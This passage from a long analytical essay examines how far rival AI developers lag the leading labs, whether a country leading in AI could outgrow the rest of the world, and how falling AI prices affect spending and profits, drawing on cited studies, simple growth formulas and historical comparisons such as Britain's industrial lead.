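Many followers have roughly a tenth of the leader's computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with less computing power can train only smaller models and serve fewer users. It can also run fewer experiments, which take up most of the computing budget at AI labs. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

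In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

Secrecy helps less than one might expect. OpenAI's silence about its reasoning model o1 delayed rivals by about four months. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers a lab sells, which is called distillation. A lab can prevent this by keeping its best model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up most of the sales.

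Governments have also tried to slow diffusion. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which affects how fast Chinese labs can do their own research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Chinese labs partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Beyond that, the gap is harder to predict because China may learn to make competitive chips itself.

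Washington has more recently turned its attention to distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The practice isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In the catch-up equation, chip controls increase the leader's edge, while an effective ban on distillation would reduce δ, and either change makes the settled gap larger.

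In October 2026, China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The rules as drafted would therefore leave Chinese open-weight models largely available, and those models are the easiest way for the rest of the world to keep up.

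### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, the best of which are mainly Chinese, with the best closed ones. We can infer little from them about rivals that keep their models closed, some of which are much closer to the frontier.

Epoch AI maintains a capabilities index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged by finding the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

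"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open-weight model passes if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag for 2026 rose to six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap equals nearly seven months of progress.

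The newest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures from release days understate the usual lag.

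The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight model matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months during most of 2025. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held since July.

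Epoch AI's October estimate is similar, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October, the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

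| Measurement | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

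Around the middle of 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for public tests. Part of the difference could also come from the testing itself. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

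A lag of four to ten months is compatible with very different values of δ. If a follower keeps pace with the leader, δ equals the share of its progress that comes from copying, divided by the lag in years. A follower that is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying has a δ of 1.6. With the same lag but only 20 percent from copying, δ is 0.4, and a ban on distillation would hardly affect the follower. Nobody has directly measured the share that comes from copying, and Gan's figure of 81 percent is an output of the model.

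### Why the market hasn't tipped

If the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year, a rival four months behind the leader must spend about 2.2 times as much to supply the same capability. Under the share formula with σ = 4, the leader should then outsell that rival ten to one. With the eight-month lag found on some private tests, the ratio would be a hundred to one. But Chinese open-weight models handle most of the activity on OpenRouter, and among companies that buy directly from the labs, no supplier has more than about a third of the market.

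This is largely because the leaders don't pass their advantage on to buyers. They charge for the best quality and have training costs to recover, while open-weight models are available at little more than the cost of running them. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that matched it, cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use advertised prices, so the true running costs may differ. But buyers get more for each dollar from the follower on tasks that both models can do, so the leader's advantage matters only on tasks the follower can't do.

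Closed rivals are less than four months behind. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, the top five models on Epoch AI's general index came from three companies and were within 3 points of one another, or less than three months of progress. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved 5 points ahead of the October leaders. If customers take a year to change suppliers and the lead changes every few months, no company leads long enough to collect the share predicted by the formula.

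*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks 422 models on LM Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A 100-point advantage means winning about 64 percent of the votes. If a company trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next model typically gained almost 5 points more in the first category.

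The models still differed, however. Google's and Meta's were relatively good at creative writing and weak at programming and mathematics, and some such differences lasted for the whole period, which keeps σ down. Use on OpenRouter also became less concentrated. The effective number of developers, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

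Raman and colleagues don't show that closer competition caused use to spread more widely. Votes on everyday questions may also hide differences that matter in difficult work, which would explain why LM Arena became more crowded while Epoch AI's measured lag did not shrink. Quality still attracts customers. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70 percent of the OpenRouter use in the study.

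### When diffusion slows

Rivals have copied AI advances quickly so far, but leading firms have reasons to slow copying down, and in the wider American economy they may have succeeded. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, 2023) tries to explain why, over several decades, American industries became more concentrated, markups rose and fewer new firms appeared. In its model, a leader and a follower compete in each industry. Both can innovate, and the follower can also catch up when the leader's knowledge reaches it.

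They then changed one thing at a time to see which change reproduced the trends. Lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry each explained some of them, but slower diffusion of knowledge explained the most. When copying gets harder, leaders pull further ahead and raise their markups. Followers that see little chance of catching up do less research, and fewer new firms enter. Leaders without close rivals eventually put less effort into research too, which would help explain why productivity growth was slow while concentration rose.

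Akcigit and Ates inferred the slowdown from how well it fits the other trends, so their result depends on the model. They also offer some separate evidence from patents. Ownership became more concentrated among the firms that already held the most patents, and big firms increasingly seemed to use patents to keep others out. Keeping others out is one of the two explanations that Autor and colleagues left open for the rise of superstar firms. In AI, secrecy, contract terms and restricted access have mattered more than patents, but they could have the same effect. If they halved δ, the settled log gap would double, and a leader 1.65 times as good as its follower would become 2.7 times as good without doing any better research.

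### Can a short lead be decisive?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that any of this matters much for power between states. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country that falls behind "can just steal the tech and catch up". He allows that a lead might change the outcome of a badly timed war, or be decisive if AI improved itself explosively. But he doubts that present methods will lead to explosive self-improvement, because computing power is often the limiting resource.

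Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, had argued against this kind of reassurance in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). He wrote that even gradual progress can make a short lead enormous. If AI made research ten times as fast, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace. A leader could also hoard its inventions instead of selling them, leaving rivals less to copy.

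In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A follower that stayed six months behind would look close for the first year, but would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

In the catch-up equation, if AI speeds up copying as much as research, the edge and δ grow in proportion and the settled gap stays the same. If it speeds up only research, the gap grows. AI should be good at reconstructing a rival's methods, which favors Alexander. But a follower also has to train a new model and build data centers, and those steps will probably speed up less. So Kokotajlo seems right that an acceleration would make short leads larger, but his argument depends on an acceleration, and there is little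 sign of one yet. At the pace of 2026, a six-month lead is about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The atomic bomb shows that a temporary lead can be enough if its holder acts in time. The American monopoly lasted only four years, but the United States used the bomb within weeks of first testing it, and Alexander agrees that this lead was enough to win the war. A country with a few months' lead in AI would have to use it just as quickly to gain something rivals couldn't copy, such as a military victory or a much larger economy.

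## Whether a leading country could outgrow the others

A lead in AI can increase a country's share of world output only by making its economy grow faster than the rest of the world's. How large the share becomes depends on how much faster the economy grows and for how long.

### Ordinary growth

If all countries grow at the same rate, their shares of world output stay constant. Suppose instead that a country with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share, grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest. It will have about 38 percent after 20 years. The time it needs to pass half follows from a short formula:

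years to half = ln(rest of the world's output ÷ leader's output) ÷ growth advantage

The rest of the world's economy starts out three times as large as the leader's. The time the leader needs to match it is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, divided by the gap in annual growth rates. That is about 37 years if the leader grows 3 percentage points faster, and about 11 years if it grows 10 points faster.

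Some countries have outgrown the world by more than 3 percentage points a year for decades. Maddison (2003) estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* that American output grew by 4.2 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, while world output grew by 0.9 percent. The American share of world output rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent, partly because the country's population quadrupled. Japan grew 4.4 points a year faster than the world from 1950 to 1973, largely by catching up with richer countries. No economy in Maddison's tables outgrew the world by as much as 5 points a year over any of his periods.

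Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) cites two. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Anthropic calculated in late 2025 that existing models could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. If only the United States benefited, Acemoglu's figure would lift its share of world output from 25.0 to 25.1 percent. At Anthropic's rate, that share would take about 61 years to pass half. Today's models can do much more than the ones behind either estimate, but other countries use them too, which reduces the American advantage.

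### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in August 2025 that a head start could matter far more if growth became superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate kept rising. He assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) that automates physical as well as cognitive labor. Today a country can't use its extra output to increase its population. With AGI, it could use that output to build more robots and computers, which would produce more output for building still more of them.

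Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets the speed. The initial growth rate is k times Y0, so a larger economy grows faster from the beginning. Take a leader with an output of 3, a follower with an output of 2, and k equal to 0.01:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
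|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 300% | 98% |

Four months later the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation has to fail before then. The leader's final share depends on how fast growth gets before it stops accelerating. The follower takes the same path as the leader, about 17 years behind. If growth stopped accelerating at 10 percent a year, that gap would leave the leader with 84 percent of the two countries' output. If growth accelerated until output doubled every two years, the leader would have more than 99 percent. Davidson finds it plausible that the limits of technology would allow output to double within weeks.

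If two otherwise equal economies follow the same growth path six months apart, and output doubles every year, the leader produces 59 percent of their combined output. For its share to reach 99 percent, output in both economies would have to double about every four weeks.

So the argument requires much more than a moderate lead in AI like today's. Sytsma's model of two blocs also assumes AI that can do any human job, but Davidson's argument requires machines that can build more machines very quickly. If AI did only office work, growth would still depend on the supply of builders, factories and power plants. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much, and he calls his own conclusions tentative.

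### Why the leader would need half of world output

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. A United States with 25 percent of world output couldn't outgrow the rest by itself, because the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and, under the same equation, grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Above that level, it could do so even if it refused to trade. It could also threaten to refuse trade in order to get terms that protect its lead.

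He thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output. With the same relative growth, China's share would rise from about 20 percent to two-thirds.

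But this comparison covers four centuries, and much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution. In Maddison's tables, Britain's share of world output went from 1.1 percent in 1500 to 2.9 percent in 1700 and 9.0 percent in 1870. From 1700 to 1870, British output grew about 3.3-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative increase would take the United States to 52 percent of world output, barely more than half.

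Alternatively, a group of allies could start with a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country that stopped trading would lose goods it can't make. The United States would have to reinvent the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doesn't think it would be decisive. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. With output doubling every year, the leader would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell.

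The argument's weak point is its assumption that both sides lose the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose a third of theirs. The leader's share drops to 43 percent, and by Davidson's rule the others can now outgrow it.

Unequal losses are quite possible because suppliers in several countries control parts of the AI supply chain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Japan makes roughly 90 percent of two kinds of material that chip factories need, and China dominates the processing of rare earths. The Council expects the American share of leading-edge chip manufacturing to reach only about 28 percent by 2032, despite large subsidies, and concludes that no country can win economically on its own.

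The leader gains little from milder barriers. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models a moderate increase in friction between an AI-rich country and another country. In the most favorable case, the AI-rich country's welfare rises by 0.08 percent, mainly because it gets better prices for its exports. If the two countries have the same amount of AI capital and equally easy credit, each loses 0.42 percent.

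### Stopping the spread of technology

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to a leading country outgrowing the others. Followers could catch up in the ways AI developers do now, and by taking apart the leader's robots to copy them. Japan, South Korea and China all grew quickly by adopting technology others had developed.

A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to keep other countries from learning from its technology, and its own companies would work against that. When an American firm sells advanced machinery to Germany, the firm keeps the revenue, while the United States as a whole loses some of its share of future output because German industry learns from the machines. The government would therefore have to ban many sales that make both the seller and the country richer. Few American voters or companies have any reason to prefer outgrowing other countries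 to getting as rich as possible.

Production would also tend to spread abroad without any copying. AI that can design a better robot still needs workers, factories and raw materials to build it, and most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. AI companies competing for customers would sell their services to the owners of foreign factories. If those factories built robots, and the robots built more robots nearby, each generation of machines would be as widely distributed as the last. Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies might eventually buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy American technology. Even if American companies took the profits, foreign governments could tax the factories' output.

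Dominance would therefore take a deliberate and well-coordinated effort. He suggests that a small group that seized power in the United States could attempt this by using obedient AI to run the government and block exports. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether such an effort would succeed.

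### Keeping the allies together

An alliance that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join.

He replies that allies might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the group together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

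That last answer helps only a country that has a majority by itself. The allied group would be fragile at 50.5 percent, because it would lose its majority if Australia left with its 1.5 percent. Each small member could demand large concessions for staying.

Producing a majority of world output also wouldn't let a country completely dominate the others. Davidson sets military questions aside, but nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and power. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia. A far richer country might one day find a defense against nuclear attack, but that would require a technological achievement well beyond economic growth.

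### Space, and a single company

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others would catch up. They couldn't catch up if the leader had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources, because its rivals would see the danger.

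In an appendix, he asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. Before rivals caught up, it would also have to acquire more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

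He expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would become less than $1.7 trillion in nine months, and passing $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years. In a later note, he said the race should start after AI had rapidly improved its own software, which makes the scenario more plausible. A company could also coordinate its decisions better than a country can. But he still considered success unlikely, because the company would have to do all this while governments stood by despite strong security reasons to intervene.

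### A permanent periphery

Countries can fall far behind without any one country taking over the world economy. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Leicht warned that this could happen to the 193 countries with no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. Americans who lose their jobs can vote for a government that is able to redistribute AI profits, but workers elsewhere can't.

He expects access to the best models to become less equal. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, no organization outside the United States had access, and the US government intervened when the company planned to give more organizations access. Developers short of computing power may serve domestic customers first. In some fields, a slightly older model could be nearly worthless because it competes directly with newer ones. A bank whose trading software is two months behind may lose money to its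 rivals even if the software is very good.

Exporters would also suffer, since foreign competitors with better AI could undercut them. Leicht thinks governments will be tempted to protect their firms and build national AI industries. Those firms would then have to use inferior AI, become less competitive and need still more protection. He recommends that governments offer American developers sites and electricity for data centers in return for guaranteed access to their AI.

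The countries in his periphery would not be poor. He concedes that they would keep growing at roughly the usual modern pace and would still find things to export, but exports such as machines and suits would buy a shrinking share of a much larger world economy. Countries that control a bottleneck, such as Taiwan in chips or South Korea in memory, might avoid this decline.

### What trade protects

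The principle of *comparative advantage* explains why a country can trade profitably even if another country is better at everything. Suppose a worker in the leading country, using AI, can produce 20 designs or 4 machines a day, while a worker in a second country can produce 1 design or 2 machines. For each machine it makes, the leader gives up 5 designs, but the second country gives up only half a design. If the second country trades one machine for 2 of the leader's designs, the leader ends up with 3 more designs than if it had made the machine itself, and the second country gets for half a day's work what would otherwise take two days.

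If AI then makes the leader ten times as productive at both tasks, the leader must still give up 5 designs to make a machine, so trade remains worthwhile. The richer leader may want more machines and offer up to 5 designs for each. The second country gains, but much less than the leader, roughly as Leicht predicts.

The result is different if AI makes the leader better only at building machines. If its workers can produce 20 designs or 20 machines a day, it will trade no more than 1 design for a machine. The second country now gets at most half as many designs for its machines as before. It is still better off trading than making its own designs, but worse off than before the leader's progress.

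Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI could hurt many developing countries, which export natural resources and goods made with cheap labor. AI may reduce the need for both. This would worsen these countries' *terms of trade*, the price of their exports relative to their imports, possibly by enough to make whole nations poorer. A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries on a comparable scale.

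Faster growth can also worsen the leader's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) use this effect in *The World Income Distribution* to explain why the gaps between rich and poor countries changed little from 1960 to 1990. A country that invests and grows faster than others has to sell more of its products abroad, which lowers their price. This reduces the return on investment at home, while demand for other countries' products rises. They estimate that each extra percentage point of growth goes with a 0.6-point fall in a country's terms of trade. If the leader grew 3 points faster each year for 20 years, a unit of its exports would buy about 30 percent less.

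Falling prices slow a country's growth only if countries make different things. If foreign and domestic goods were perfect substitutes, a country could expand without lowering its prices. AI that let the leader make good copies of Japanese machines and Italian suits would therefore weaken this effect. The 0.6 estimate also describes growth from investment with technology held constant, whereas a leader in AI might keep inventing products that nobody else sells. Trade should slow the leader's rise, but probably by less than the estimate suggests.

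Forecasts based on more ordinary AI show small gaps between countries. Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2025) simulated AI's effects up to 2040. If poorer countries don't catch up in digital technology, incomes rise by 14 percent in rich countries and by less elsewhere, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. That 14 percent is less than 1 percent a year. With better policies and faster adoption of AI, output in low-income countries rises by 15.3 percent, according to *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income economies* (Shipena, 2025).

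### Britain's lead and how it ended

The Industrial Revolution gave Britain a technological lead over the rest of the world, but its output per person grew by only 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870, according to *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022). Britain pulled ahead largely because it had fewer and milder slumps than other countries.

Maddison's estimates show how shares of world output changed:

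| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Germany | 3.7% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| United States | 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 18.9% |
| China | 22.3% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| India | 24.4% | 16.0% | 12.1% | 7.5% |

Britain's share of world industry was much larger than its share of total world output. *World Capitalism*, a set of university lecture slides, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 32 percent in 1870, but in Maddison's tables its share of total output never reached a tenth.

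The British government tried to stop its technology from spreading. It barred skilled mechanics from leaving the country until 1825 and banned exports of textile machinery until 1843. Many workers left anyway and introduced the new methods abroad, as Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* describes. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

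After 1870, the follower countries grew faster than Britain. According to Crafts, Germany gained a comparative advantage in several new industries, and its share of world manufactured exports rose while Britain's fell. By the early twentieth century, the United States had a higher income per person than Britain. Broadberry attributes the American and German overtaking mostly to workers leaving farms and to improvements in services, and less to changes in relative manufacturing productivity. He also blames barriers to competition in Britain, which slowed its response to new technology.

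China's experience resembles Leicht's periphery, except that living standards fell. Between 1820 and 1913 its total output grew by about 6 percent, but output per person fell by 8 percent and its share of the world economy dropped from a third to less than a tenth. Wars, rebellions and foreign intervention contributed, so slow adoption of technology can't account for the whole decline.

The countries that copied Britain early did outgrow the rest as a group. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 25 percent of world output in 1820 and 54 percent in 1913. But they were never the coordinated bloc that Davidson has in mind, and many of them went to war with one another in 1914.

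## How abundance changes prices and profits

Producing much more doesn't always raise revenue. If a company sells a hundred times as many units at a two-hundredth of the old price, its revenue falls by half. The fourth premise is that cheap, widely available goods do not wipe out the leader's income. Whether it holds therefore depends on how buyers respond when AI makes some things very cheap and leaves the prices of others unchanged.

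### How plenty can shrink a producer's share

Divide everything people buy into AI-made goods and other goods, with ε measuring how readily buyers switch between the two. If ε is the same at every price and people start out spending equal amounts on the two kinds:

quantity ratio = (relative price)^(−ε)

Here the relative price is a fraction of its starting level, so a 100-fold fall makes it 0.01, and the quantity ratio is also relative to its starting level. Spending is price times quantity, which adds 1 to the exponent:

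spending on AI-made goods ÷ spending on other goods = (relative price)^(1 − ε)

Suppose AI-made goods become 100 times cheaper. If ε is 0.5, the ratio of spending on AI-made goods to spending on everything else is 0.01^0.5, or 0.1, so AI-made goods take about 9 percent of total spending. If ε is 2, the ratio is 0.01^(−1), or 100, and they take 99 percent.

| ε | AI-made goods' share of spending | Quantity of AI-made goods | Purchasing power |
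|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 18 times as much | 3.3 times as high |
| 1 | 50% | 100 times as much | 10 times as high |
| 2 | 99% | 198 times as much | about 50 times as high |

The last column shows how much more money a buyer would have needed at the old prices to be equally well off. Buyers gain in every row, but they gain least when ε is low, because they soon have all the AI-made goods they want and still pay full price for everything else. At ε = 0.5, their purchasing power would only quadruple even if AI-made goods became free.

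This formula gives the share of all spending that goes to AI-made goods, and the share formula for rival suppliers divides that spending among companies. With σ = 10, a company with a 20 percent lead over its only rival gets 84 percent of AI sales. When AI-made goods account for half of all spending, that is 42 percent of the total. After the 100-fold price fall, the company still gets 84 percent of AI sales, which is less than 8 percent of all spending if ε is 0.5 and 83 percent if ε is 2.

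### Cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why goods that are hard to produce more efficiently take up a growing share of spending. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 shirts a day and a barber gives 10 haircuts for the same pay, so a haircut costs the same as a shirt. New machines then let the factory worker make 100 shirts a day. Barbers' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or nobody would become a barber, so a haircut now costs as much as 10 shirts. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Despite the name, people are better off, because a day's pay still buys 10 haircuts and now buys 100 shirts instead of 10.

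Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Automation lowers the share of income that goes to machines by making automated tasks cheaper, so that each task takes a smaller share of spending, but it also raises machines' share by increasing the number of automated tasks.

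Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, ε = 0.5, and automation makes a task 100 times cheaper. Each automated task then receives a tenth as much spending as one that people still do. Automated tasks account for 9 percent of spending when 50 are automated, 47 percent when 90 are, and 91 percent when 99 are. A leader in AI could therefore end up with a small part of the economy if AI does half of all work, but could still have most of it if AI does nearly all.

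In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to past American growth and use the results to model future growth. In their model, growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, but very slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The effect is slow because people still do some tasks even when rapidly improving machines do most of them, and people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*.

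This forecast is based on the pace of past automation. If AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, it would produce more growth sooner. But as long as some essential tasks were not automated, spending on these weak links would still rise.

### What is known about ε

Farming is the best-known example of an industry that shrank because it became more productive. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent now, although food is far more plentiful.

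This doesn't prove that ε is low, because demand for food also grows more slowly than income, so farming would have lost part of its share even if its prices hadn't fallen. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi tried to separate the two causes using American data from 1947 on. When they sorted spending by final product, rising income explained most of the shift among farm goods, manufactured goods and services. When they sorted it by the industry that did the work, relative prices explained most of it, and the best-fitting model had almost no substitution among the three. The first method counts a restaurant meal as a service, while the second divides its value among the farm, the food factory and the restaurant.

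The evidence supports an ε below 1 for broad categories over long periods. Narrower products can behave differently. For example, spending on computers rose for decades as they got cheaper, because people kept finding new uses for them.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of ε for AI-made goods as a group, and it may change over time. While people do most translation, for example, cheaper AI replaces some of their work, so spending on AI translation rises. Once AI does nearly all of it, little human work is left to replace, and a further price cut raises spending only if customers want a lot more translation. ε could therefore start well above 1 and later fall below it. A leader's revenue might grow rapidly for years before falling prices began to shrink its market.

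### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The 100-fold fall in the example would take two to three years at the rates Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running various models on three tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, it fell about 5-fold a year on difficult science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but there was too little data to rule out no fall at all.

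Gundlach and colleagues separated technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models alone, because their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing power. Open-weight prices fell a little under 5-fold a year on both science and mathematics. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3. Prices fell faster across all models, which may reflect shrinking profit margins, especially in mathematics, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how much.

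Epoch AI had earlier found a much wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat it for 12 cents. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that costs on one programming test halved every one to two and a half months, depending on the statistical method. The slowest of those rates is about a 30-fold drop a year.

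The lower estimates are more convincing. Epoch AI's range was for the price per token, but newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question because they reason at length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a footnote and adds that developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests. It estimates that the overall cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, one level of performance on a hard mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about 5-fold a year.

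Even this may overstate the savings on real work, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar tasks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle complicated work, however well developers train them.

### Why the best models stay expensive

The price of a given level of AI ability falls every year, but many customers want the newest level. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

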